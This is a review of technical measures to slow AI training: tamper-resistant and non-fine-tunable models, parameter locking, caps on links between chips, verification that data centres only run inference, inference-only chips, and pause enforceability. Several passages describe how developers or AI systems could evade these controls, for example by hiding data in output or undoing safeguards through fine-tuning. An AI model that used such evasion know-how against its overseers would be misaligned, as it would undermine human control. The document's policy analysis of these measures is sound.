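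A government could in principle require developers to encrypt their largest training runs and use the overhead as a throttle. The throttle would be hard to control because its strength would depend on the state of cryptographic software. An improvement of about 24-fold, like the one for BERT-Base, would shorten the delay by two years. The throttle would also be extremely wasteful. With an overhead of 10,000, a developer would use all its chips and electricity to make progress that would otherwise take one ten-thousandth of them. A direct limit on compute would cause the same delay and free the remaining chips for other work, though it would not keep the finished model locked.

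The larger problem is that the overhead slows only developers who encrypt. With a 10,000-fold overhead, a developer that broke the rule would gain a 5.7-year lead over one that obeyed it, and a stronger throttle would increase the incentive to cheat. To enforce the rule, a regulator would need licensed chips or reliable inspections, but it could use either one to limit compute directly.

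## Models designed to be costly to train further

Encryption slows every calculation with a model, including the useful ones. Another approach is to leave the model unencrypted and fast, but choose its parameters so that further training towards one particular ability makes little progress. Researchers developed this approach mainly for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer cannot recall such a model once people have copied it, and they can fine-tune it to add abilities, or restore ones the developer suppressed, for a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training.

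### Training against a simulated attacker

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) gave such models their name. They are poor starting points for training on the task their developer wants to block, but nothing in them is destroyed.

Ordinary safety training makes a model bad at an unwanted task, but the model may improve quickly with further training. Suppose two versions of a model both start with an error of 1.0 on that task. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, version A's error is 0.2 and version B's is 0.9. Measuring only the starting error would miss this difference, so Henderson and colleagues also measure the error after fine-tuning.

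Their method has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a program plays the attacker and fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted task for *K* steps. Let θ be the parameters the developer would release, and θ₁ to θ_*K* the attacker's parameters after each step. If *L*_wanted and *L*_unwanted are the errors on the two tasks, the outer loop adjusts θ to minimise

*L*_wanted(θ) − (1/*K*) × [*L*_unwanted(θ₁) + … + *L*_unwanted(θ_*K*)].

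The first term keeps the model good at its permitted task. Because of the minus sign, the total also falls when the attacker's error stays high throughout the simulated fine-tuning. The program keeps improving the attacker's learning rate and output layer so that the model doesn't just learn to resist a weak attacker.

A model that chooses between two answers has the highest error when it always gives the wrong one, but an attacker could then reverse every answer. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker make that correction before measuring the error.

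The researchers tested the method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, with a collection of professional biographies. They wanted the model to recognise each person's profession but not their gender. Even when the attacker could try 50 combinations of settings and fine-tune for up to 1,000 steps, the protected model identified gender about as badly as a network that started from random parameters. Simulating 16 steps during training was enough for this, while simulating none gave almost no protection. The model remained good at recognising professions, though the researchers had trained it directly on that task.

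The experiment measured how much an attacker with little data gains from the released model. With plenty of data, the attacker's main gain is in compute:

compute saved = compute needed from random parameters − compute needed from the released model,

with both measured at the same level of performance. Complete protection would bring this to zero. Henderson and colleagues defined the quantity but left it to future work, so their result says little about how far the method would slow an attacker who had enough examples.

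### Making fine-tuning as hard as starting again

In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to larger image models. Their goal, which they called "non-fine-tunable learning", was to make fine-tuning for a forbidden task take at least as many resources as training a new model. Their program alternates between making simulated fine-tuning less successful and training the model normally on its permitted task.

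Maximising the usual measure of error made the process unstable, because the corrections grew with the error. Sometimes the calculation broke down completely. The team switched to measures whose corrections shrink as the model's answers become useless, so that the model settles in that state.

The researchers' main test used an image classifier with 53.9 million parameters that recognised ten kinds of object. They tried to stop it from learning CIFAR-10, a different set of images showing animals and vehicles. After 5,000 fine-tuning updates, the unprotected classifier identified about 85 per cent of the new images correctly, and a network trained from scratch identified 63 per cent. The protected classifier identified only 10 to 15 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from random guessing. Protection reduced its accuracy on the original task from 99.6 to 96.2 per cent.

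The block weakened when the researchers tried other standard training settings and trained for longer. In two cases accuracy eventually reached 76 and 79 per cent, which was somewhat better than training from scratch but took about ten times the effort. An attacker would therefore do better to train from scratch if moderate accuracy were enough, but could still benefit from the protected model if they wanted the best result.

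A test on an image generator gave a similar result. After 20 passes over a collection of faces, the protected generator's error was still 0.705, compared with 0.479 for one trained from scratch. The protected generator's error on the original images rose only from 0.478 to 0.500.

### Tamper resistance in language models

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, worked with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a version of the language model used in the encryption tests. Their method, called TAR, starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and then trains it against simulated attacks of 64 steps each. It minimises

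λ_TR × average of *L*_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × *L*_retain(θ).

The first term is small if the safeguard still works after an attack, and the second is small if the model still predicts harmless text well and processes it much as before. The two λs are the weights on these terms. In the biosecurity and cybersecurity tests, the weight on resistance was four times the weight on keeping other abilities.

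The researchers first tried to maximise the attacker's error, as Henderson and colleagues had done. The model learned to make the error jump in the first few steps of an attack, but the error then fell again. Rewarding the model for uncertainty about the next word worked better and eventually stopped the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

They tested the model with multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons, where guessing gives 25 per cent. The results after tampering are averages over 24 to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of which ran for 500 steps:

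| Blocked subject | Original model | TAR before tampering | TAR after tampering | Four other methods after tampering | Score in other subjects, original and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61–66% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44–48% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41–42% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR kept scores in the blocked subjects fairly close to guessing, but the model lost an average of 10.6 percentage points in other subjects, or about a sixth of its score. It was also less resistant to some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from those in its training. TAR did much less to preserve a model's refusal of harmful requests. After tampering, attempts to bypass the refusals succeeded 64 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for a model with ordinary refusal training.

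Tamirisa and colleagues assumed that the attacker would not use a significant fraction of the pretraining compute, because an attacker willing to use that much could train a model without any safeguard. An attack of 500 steps is short, but its share of pretraining compute can't be calculated without knowing how much text each step uses.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Safeguards added after pretraining may fail because they leave the underlying knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning the knowledge at all. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

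The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A milder version, used in the last part of training, used a small language model to review those documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering increased training compute by less than 1 per cent, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. The models substantially resisted this training for the full 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. It used about 0.055 per cent as much compute as pretraining, since pretraining had used 550 billion tokens and each token takes roughly the same computation.

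The same percentage of the 29-day frontier run in earlier examples would be about 23 minutes of work on its 100,000 chips. This is only a lower bound on the delay, because the test stopped before the protection failed. Nobody knows whether the percentage would hold for larger models. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms and that an attacker who could run 100 steps could probably run thousands more.

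They expect attackers to find good data harder to get than compute. The research version of their fine-tuning dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material might require rarer expertise. But they could not say how much data an attacker would need, and a developer with its own experts and a large dataset would not face the same shortage.

Filtering cannot stop a model from using information it receives later, and the filtered models could use a passage containing the answer when the researchers supplied one. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented the models from using the passage, but no combination of safeguards the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Training the filtered models on false information about biology brought no clear benefit over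 filtering alone. It seemed to slow later fine-tuning slightly, but often raised their scores on the subject that had been filtered out.

The method also seems to work better for precise facts than for general habits. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were not consistently harder to turn towards harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn an obscure scientific fact, but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to obey from almost anywhere in its training data.

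### How long the protection lasts

TAR has performed worse in outside tests than in its developers' own. O'Brien and colleagues report that two research teams found models trained with TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. They also list numerous studies in which several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer undid existing safeguards, sometimes without relevant data. In their own tests, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly defeated circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

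Newer work suggests that the problem remains. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) states its general finding in its title. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the full range of changes that people can make to a released model. These include fine-tuning it, editing its parameters directly, merging it with another model, and using its answers to train a different model.

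The defences are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis of evaluation and offers a common set of tests, which it applies to 21 open-weight models using nine kinds of tampering. Companies rarely publish results of such tests on their own models. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only known frontier open-weight model with published results from hostile fine-tuning before release.

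### Locking the parameters with a key

A developer can also make the parameters useless to anyone without a key. Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, designed a scheme for companies that sell access to their models. It takes one master key and uses a standard procedure to derive a separate key for each parameter. A computer stores every parameter as a string of bits. Deep-Lock flips the bits wherever the parameter's key has a 1, then uses a fixed table to replace the result with a different string:

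locked parameter = table(parameter ⊕ key).

The symbol ⊕ stands for the bit-flipping. If a parameter is 1011 and its key is 0110, flipping the middle two bits gives 1101, which the table might turn into 0010. To unlock the parameter, the computer looks up 0010 in the reverse table and flips the same two bits again. The table and the procedure for deriving keys come from AES, a widely used encryption standard.

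The researchers locked three small image classifiers with between 86,000 and 1.25 million parameters. Each kept its original accuracy when given the right key, although the largest took noticeably longer to respond. All three performed at chance with a wrong key, and fine-tuning the locked classifiers on 10 per cent of the original training data did not raise their accuracy above chance. A similar attack on an earlier scheme, which trains the network with the key built in, had recovered 79 to 82 per cent accuracy.

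An attacker with that much data does not need the locked parameters. The network's structure is public, so the attacker could train the same network from random parameters. Mihara's encrypted network, for example, learned to recognise handwritten digits from only 4,800 images, fewer than the 6,000 in a tenth of the digit collection that Alam and colleagues used.

Deep-Lock decrypts the parameters again for each query, so that no unlocked copy of the whole model stays in memory. The master key can sit in a security chip. However, the processor still needs the decrypted parameters to do the arithmetic, and somebody who controls the machine may be able to copy them. Anyone who has the master key can also decrypt every parameter and save an ordinary copy of the model, which Deep-Lock does not make harder to train further. Computing on encrypted parameters would avoid exposing them during the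 arithmetic, but with the enormous overhead described in the previous section.

### One blocked ability and general progress

None of these experiments tried to make it harder to improve a model's general capabilities. The training methods all include a term that preserves the model's other abilities, and filtering is meant to remove one subject without affecting the rest. The broadest block is a version of SOPHON that suppresses every way of classifying a certain kind of image, such as faces, but it does not suppress the model's original task. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* cites a 2026 paper on the limits of controlling how quickly fine-tuning progresses as a safety measure for open-weight models.

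Extending the existing methods to general ability would be hard because the developer has to define the unwanted task and collect examples of it. This is possible for a known subject such as virology, but much harder for abilities that nobody has foreseen, which are the main worry about a sudden jump in capability. Blocking all learning would avoid the need to define unwanted tasks, but it would also stop people from adapting the model to useful ones.

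Even a perfect block on further training would have a limited effect on a developer with its own data and chips. It could only make the released model useless as a starting point, so the extra cost would be at most that of training a comparable model from scratch, which frontier companies routinely pay. A company that protected its own model would probably keep the unprotected version and could continue training from there. To prevent this, a regulator would need another control over the company's training, such as approval between stages.

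The methods could slow groups that cannot afford to pretrain a model and depend on open-weight ones. Without the head start those models provide, the groups might be unable to develop a dangerous ability, at least for a while. But one unprotected model of similar ability would be enough to restore that head start. Henderson and colleagues make the same point about restrictions on access, which work only if every developer able to train a comparable model agrees to them.

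## Slowing training while leaving existing models usable

A regulator could restrict a whole data centre so that its chips can run finished models but not train new ones. Making a single model hard to retrain would have little effect on a company that can start again with its own chips. A lapsed operating licence would slow both training and running models, while a limit on training alone would let people keep the AI systems they already use. This would make a slowdown less disruptive and perhaps easier for governments to accept.

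Slowing only training would leave any danger from existing models in place. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats restricting training, inference and post-training as three separate capacities that a government might need. Once somebody has trained a dangerous system, limits on training do little about it, so the government has to control inference instead.

### Why training needs faster links

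In conventional training, groups of chips work on different examples at the same time. Each group calculates how the model's parameters should change, and the groups combine their results before the next step so that they all keep training the same model. The update they exchange contains a number for every parameter, so at two bytes per number, a five-billion-parameter model produces a 10-gigabyte (GB) update.

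Inference needs much less communication between groups. A question goes in as text, an answer comes out as text, and each token takes up about four bytes. A limit on the links between groups could therefore hold back training while barely affecting inference. The table shows how long a 10 GB update takes at different speeds, and the total for a run with 10,000 updates, ignoring the time for the calculations themselves:

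| Link | Speed | One update | 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast network between racks of chips | 400 GB/s | 0.025 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Proposed limit outside a fixed group | 1 GB/s | 10 seconds | 28 hours |
| Ordinary network cable | 100 MB/s | 100 seconds | 12 days |
| Cap meant for text only | 100 KB/s | 28 hours | 32 years |

Frontier models are much larger than the one in this example. A model with a trillion parameters would produce an update of 2,000 GB, so every duration in the table would be 200 times as long unless engineers compressed the update.

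Google's figures for 2025 allow a rough estimate of the bandwidth inference needs. The company processed about 480 trillion tokens a month and had computing power equal to roughly three million H100 chips. That averages about 6,200 tokens, or 25 KB, per second for a rack with the power of 100 H100s. The average includes chips that were not serving users, so a busy rack would need more. A 100 KB/s cap would leave some room for text but very little for images or video, and that room would shrink as people used AI more.

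### Limiting the links

Heim and colleagues suggested chips with limited connections. Ansari discusses a version in which each chip could exchange data at no more than 1 GB/s with chips outside an authorised group, or "pod". Such chips still do not exist, and nobody has published an analysis of where the limit should be. By the table's arithmetic, a 1 GB/s limit would add about a day to the example run, but more than seven months if the model had a trillion parameters.

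For data centres that already exist, inspectors could have the fast cables between racks removed, leaving only ordinary ones. This is easy to check visually, but at 100 MB/s the communication in the example run still takes only 12 days. A stricter method would put a simple device on each cable that measures traffic and caps it at 100 KB/s. The most practical place for these devices is the boundary of a rack, because the connections inside are too dense to monitor one by one. Operators would still need a fast, supervised channel for loading approved models. Both methods could probably be ready within a year.

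Rules about network speed have some precedent. The US executive order of 2023 covered cloud companies whose computing clusters exceeded both 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of network bandwidth, but only required them to report. *Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty on halting AI development would let an international agency restrict the speed and delay of links between chips to separate permitted inference from prohibited training.

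Ma, Forzani and colleagues see a general weakness in existing proposals for hardware controls, including devices that monitor the network between chips. The controls are either on or off, and their designers must know in advance which channel a threat will use.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Engineers can reduce the communication needed for training by having each group of chips train its own copy of the model for a while before the groups merge their results. Some published methods allow hundreds of training steps between merges, and others compress the updates about a hundredfold with little loss in performance.

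These savings could undo much of a cap's effect. If the groups in the example exchanged results only once every 500 steps, 10,000 steps would need 20 exchanges, which would take 23 days at 100 KB/s instead of 32 years. For a model with a trillion parameters, the 20 exchanges would take almost 13 years, or about 46 days with hundredfold compression. The 46-day figure assumes that both techniques work as well together on a frontier model as they have separately on smaller ones.

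The largest published examples of distributed training are still far from the frontier. Ansari cites models with about 10 billion parameters, but that figure is already out of date. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect used computers around the world for reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion parameters.

Reinforcement learning weakens the separation between training and inference in another way, because generating the model's practice attempts is inference and takes up most of the computation. A developer with permission to use nearly all its chips for inference could generate the attempts there and calculate the updates on far fewer chips elsewhere. Both kinds of work would look much like what the rules allowed, except that the developer would have to move new versions of the model onto the inference chips and move the useful attempts off them.

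Link limits also do little to stop research on small models, because a single rack can train many of them without outside communication. Developers often use small models to find better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly points out that checks on registered chips cannot prevent researchers in secret data centres from using unregistered chips to find better algorithms and train models with them.

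### Checking that inference is really inference

Inspectors could also check what happens inside a rack. In output recomputation, the developer declares which model it is running, and devices on the cables record the questions and answers. Inspectors rerun a random sample of the questions through the declared model on a computer they trust and compare the answers. If the answers match, the rack probably used that model to produce them.

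The comparison is difficult because chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding and sometimes the next word. Early prototypes could not account for about 1 per cent of the output, so a developer might hide other data in that part. Even so, the comparison would reduce the capacity for hidden data on a 100 KB/s link to about 1 KB/s, so a 10 GB update would take nearly four months.

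A memory wipe removes anything the developer has stored without permission. Inspectors have the chips fill their memory with random-looking numbers that take a long time to calculate, then request samples. A chip that quickly returns the right numbers must have them in memory. The operators then reload the approved model through the supervised channel. A hidden 1 GB model would occupy only about 0.005 per cent of the memory in a rack of 100 chips with 192 GB each, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.99 per cent of that memory.

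Proof of work and proof of memory compare a rack's capacity with its declared activity. Inspectors rerun a sample of the declared requests to estimate how much computation or memory all of them needed. If the total is close to what the hardware can provide, little capacity is left for undeclared work. Demand for AI varies over the day, so idle chips would have to run harmless filler calculations that inspectors could also check.

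How strict would these checks have to be? One researcher roughly estimated that any one of three standards would substantially slow training with current methods:

| Check | Standard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work or memory | Accounts for more than 95% of computation | Hidden inference would add little to what secret sites could already do |
| Memory wipes | Every few minutes | A 3 GB model takes more than eight hours to load at 100 KB/s |
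| Output recomputation | Less than 0.01% of output can carry hidden data | Too few practice attempts would get out to be useful for training |

The first standard assumes that a country might have 5 per cent of its chips in secret data centres. This is plausible because past intelligence estimates of rivals' weapons had a median error of about 15 per cent. If the developer also diverted 5 per cent of its declared computation, it would have only about a tenth of its original compute for reinforcement learning.

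The third standard, which allows a leak of 0.01 per cent, or one attempt in 10,000, is the least certain. Reinforcement learning starts to work less well when developers keep only one attempt in 16, but nobody has shown where between those two rates training stops being worthwhile. A looser standard might therefore be enough.

The researcher guessed that developers would need at least a year to find ways around such checks, but far less if advanced AI systems helped them. At first he was unsure whether the checks could be ready at short notice, because no prototype met any of the standards. He later decided that they could, and thought proof of memory and output recomputation in particular would probably work. No one has yet shown publicly that any of the three standards can be met in a working data centre. William Fithian, a statistician who works on a proposal discussed below, said in October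 2026 that verification tools were still in development and would probably take some time to become solid.

Without reliable checks, governments would have to use blunter rules. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies, as a stopgap, to devote all their compute to inference for outside customers. The draft treaty would require chips to be switched off wherever the agency could not be sure how they were being used, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls switching chips off a last resort, since it would eliminate the economic benefits of inference and make restraint much more costly.

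### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold chips that slow one kind of work. In early 2021, people were buying so many of its graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum that gamers struggled to find any. When the company released the GeForce RTX 3060 that February, it included software that recognised Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half, while games still ran at full speed.

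The limit on that card lasted only a few weeks, until Nvidia accidentally released a test version of its software without it. The company put a revised limit on several other cards in May. By August miners had recovered about 70 per cent of the cards' full mining speed, and in May 2022 they recovered all of it. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia removed the limit soon afterwards.

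The case shows that a chipmaker can slow one task on mass-market products without harming others. It also shows that such a limit can fail quickly when the manufacturer makes a mistake or many owners have a financial reason to remove it. Once somebody found a working method, other miners could download it.

AI training would be harder to recognise than Ethereum mining, because mining repeats one well-known calculation, while training takes many forms and shares much of its arithmetic with inference. But frontier training takes place in a small number of very large data centres, where inspectors could look for altered chips, whereas the miners' cards were spread among a vast number of buyers who faced no inspections or penalties. The failure of Nvidia's limit is therefore a strong argument against relying on software alone, but a weaker one against a limit built into the hardware and backed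 by inspections.

### Chips that can run models but not train them

Manufacturers could make chips that are practically useless for training, as an alternative to checking how flexible chips are used. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that proposes such a "hardwired pause". Governments would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models and allow inference-only chips in their place. Owners would phase out the old chips as production of the new ones increased. Nautilus interviewed two of the researchers, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday.

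An inference-only chip would restrict operations that training requires but inference does not, such as calculating gradients and writing new parameter values. Holliday said that manufacturers could also make the chips run only models that had passed a safety standard. The chips would resist training by either a person or an AI system, so a model that ran only on them could not improve itself by training a successor.

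According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), Google's first AI chip, an inference chip announced in 2016, delivered 30 times as much inference per watt as graphics chips of the time. Google's first system for training came a year later. Chips that specialise in inference can therefore be attractive products, but a chip designed for efficient inference is not necessarily hard for its owner to use for training.

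The strictest version wires one model's parameters permanently into the chip. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) describes a recent method that represents the parameters in the layout of metal wires, so the chip never fetches them from memory. This removes a large part of the work of inference, but the chip still has to store and move temporary data for each conversation. The paper itself proposes going further by using specially structured materials whose physical behaviour would perform most of the calculation.

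Fixed parameters would also make it much harder to use permitted inference for reinforcement learning, because the chip could not load each new version of the model, though it could still produce text for training a different model elsewhere. The main drawback is that any fault in the approved model would also be permanent. If somebody discovered a dangerous ability after the chips had shipped, operators could filter the model's inputs and outputs or replace the hardware, but they could not retrain the model. A chip that accepted any signed model would avoid this problem but would depend on the security of the signing key, as chips with operating licences do.

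Chips built for a single AI model already exist, as Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday note in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an opinion article about the proposal. Frequent new model releases currently make these chips a poor investment. In Mint's English version of the article, they expect a pause to make the chips more attractive because models would stay current for longer.

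### Controlling the old chips

The proposal depends on a supply chain with very few suppliers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Fithian told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of printing machine but still needs other parts from abroad. A country that openly refused to join might eventually build its own supply chain, though he thought others could slow it down considerably. TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* cautions that ASML's competitors could one day surpass it.

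Stopping production would not affect the training-capable chips already in use. Governments would have to find and register most of them, then use network limits or the checks described above until the replacements arrived. Fithian expects purchase and tax records to make large collections of chips easy to trace. He estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading public model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and argued that a company could hardly do this while claiming to use the chips for something else. The researchers accept that nobody could detect someone training a small model on a single computer.

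Some training could also continue in "scientific preserves" under international supervision, where scientists could use training-capable chips if they declared their work and kept it open to inspection.

### How long the pause could last

Holliday spoke of a pause of perhaps ten years, and the opinion article says "a decade or more". The plan assumes that both the United States and China want to pause if each can verify that the other has paused. The length of the pause also depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient, because better methods let a cheater train with fewer chips.

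*Is a pause enforceable?* introduces a separate paper, which estimates that a pause is enforceable as long as a training run needs the computing power of more than about 10,000 H100s, though a determined effort to hide the chips could raise that number. A commenter on *Is a pause enforceable?* quotes the paper's warning that even at 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors could not rule out hidden facilities with full confidence, and adds that monitoring is harder when inference is allowed than under a complete shutdown.

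Suppose a run that went beyond today's frontier needed the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, 30 times the breakdown point. If better methods cut the requirement to a third each year, the margin would be gone in about three years. It would last ten years only if efficiency improved by no more than about 40 per cent a year. A pause would probably slow these improvements, since researchers test new methods by training models, but the ten-year estimate depends on a large slowdown.

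Growth in the number of chips would shorten the pause further. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI systems while their compute keeps doubling every six months. In the paper's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it resumed two years later. The other country therefore has less and less time to notice and respond, and must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating.

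Under Gan's assumptions, the agreement remains worthwhile for both countries for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If the monitoring cost stays the same, verified safety research by both sides extends the period to 25.5 months. These numbers illustrate the model and do not measure real countries, but all fall far short of ten years.

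A hardwired pause would remove one cause of this decline. If every new chip could run models but not train them, the compute available for secret training would stop growing and then shrink as the old chips wore out. Gan does not model that case. Even with such a pause, better training methods would still shorten the time needed to catch up.

Capability would still rise during the pause, because cheap inference-only chips would let existing models work longer on each problem and let many more copies run at once. Some of those copies could look for better training methods to use after the pause. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes software that would scan questions, answers and tool use for forbidden research. But inference needs relatively few chips, so the software would give high confidence of detecting such research only if it covered virtually every cluster able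 to run these models.

### Who would benefit from a freeze

Critics of AI freezes were already worried about competition before the hardwired-pause paper appeared. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy, who works on open-source models at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, argues that whichever company had the strongest model when an industry-wide freeze began would dominate the market. He estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, says a privately coordinated slowdown would favour the few companies that already have the most compute, money and customers.

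The objection is especially strong for chips that contain a single model. A rival could not catch up through better training, and a customer who wanted to switch models would have to buy or rent different hardware. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday concede that frontier developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulation limited their market power. They also warn that governments might lose patience and the pause might not last without a complete enough count of existing chips.

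## How far a limit on compute would slow capability gain

Even if nobody hid chips or broke a lock, AI systems would still improve under a limit on compute, because researchers would keep finding ways to get more from the chips they had. How much the limit slowed capability gain would depend on how fast methods improved, and on whether they would keep improving without more chips to test them on.

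### If compute stops growing and methods keep improving

Effective compute combines the two sources of progress:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Capability tends to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute grows tenfold. Estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) imply that each tenfold increase adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

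Suppose physical compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and efficiency by a factor of *a*. A freeze on physical compute leaves only the gains in efficiency, so it slows progress by a factor of

ln(*ga*) / ln *a*.

If *g* is 5, progress slows by a factor of about 2.5 when *a* is 3 and 1.9 when *a* is 6. With *a* at 3, the best models would gain about 7 points a year instead of 18.

A cap below the size of today's largest runs would delay developers only temporarily. If a result takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the cap is 10²⁴, methods must become a hundred times as efficient before anyone can reproduce the result legally. If efficiency grows by a factor of *a* each year, that takes ln 100 / ln *a* years, which is 4.2 years when *a* is 3 and 2.6 years when it is 6. To keep the result out of reach for longer, the regulator would have to lower the cap by a factor of *a* each year. If *a* is 3, a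 cap of 10²⁴ would fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, and the regulator would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research itself to restrain progress for more than a few months.

### How fast compute and efficiency are growing

The value of 5 for *g* comes from the largest training runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in these runs has grown about fivefold a year and would be roughly 3,000 times greater by 2030 if that continued. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites a doubling time of seven months for the total stock since 2022, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. The research group Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each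 quarter had grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply only temporarily, by taking a larger share of it. If their growth was going to fall to 2.5-fold a year anyway, and efficiency improved threefold a year, a freeze would slow progress by a factor of only 1.8, because it would remove less growth.

Efficiency is hard to measure because companies often don't disclose how much compute a model took, and because compute and methods have improved together. Researchers usually estimate how much of the rise in capability comes from extra compute and attribute the rest to better methods. With few models to compare, this approach can give absurd answers. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models would imply that efficiency improves fivefold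 every month, or more than 200 million times in a year.

That example comes from a 2026 review for Epoch AI by Anson Ho, who calls efficiency the least understood driver of AI progress. His best guess is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a sixfold yearly gain by putting many models on a common capability scale, and ninefold by a second method. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three lower figures, all between about threefold and fourfold, including a 2025 guess by Amodei.

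The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year for a fixed model size and fixed data. Better training data may account for much of the rest, and Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60 for models released from 2023 to 2025. The table shows what these figures would mean if physical compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year:

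| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Slowdown from a freeze | Years until a 10²⁶ FLOP result fits under a 10²⁴ cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 4.4 times | 9.8 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 3.3 to 1.9 times | 6.6 to 2.6 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1.9 times | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1.7 times | 2.0 |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 1.6 to 1.4 times | 1.7 to 1.1 |

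MIRI measured how quickly developers can match a capability that somebody has already reached. Developers who are catching up have an easier task than those at the frontier, because they can copy published methods and learn from the stronger model's answers. The MIRI range is therefore relevant to the last column, but it is probably too high for the third column, which concerns progress at the frontier.

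### Methods that work best at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that some gains in efficiency are greater in larger runs, whereas the arithmetic so far has treated them as equal at every size. In its experiments, modern transformers were about 6 times as efficient as LSTMs, the older type of network they replaced, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the trend continues up to 10²³ FLOP, the total gain in efficiency at that scale is more than 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from two changes, the switch to transformers and a later rebalancing of model size against the amount of training data. Some of what looks like steady progress from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones that became more useful as developers scaled them up.

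If this is right, a freeze on compute would also hold back efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the point with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(efficiency, compute) × compute.

If compute is 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Under this formula, a freeze on compute would eventually stop progress.

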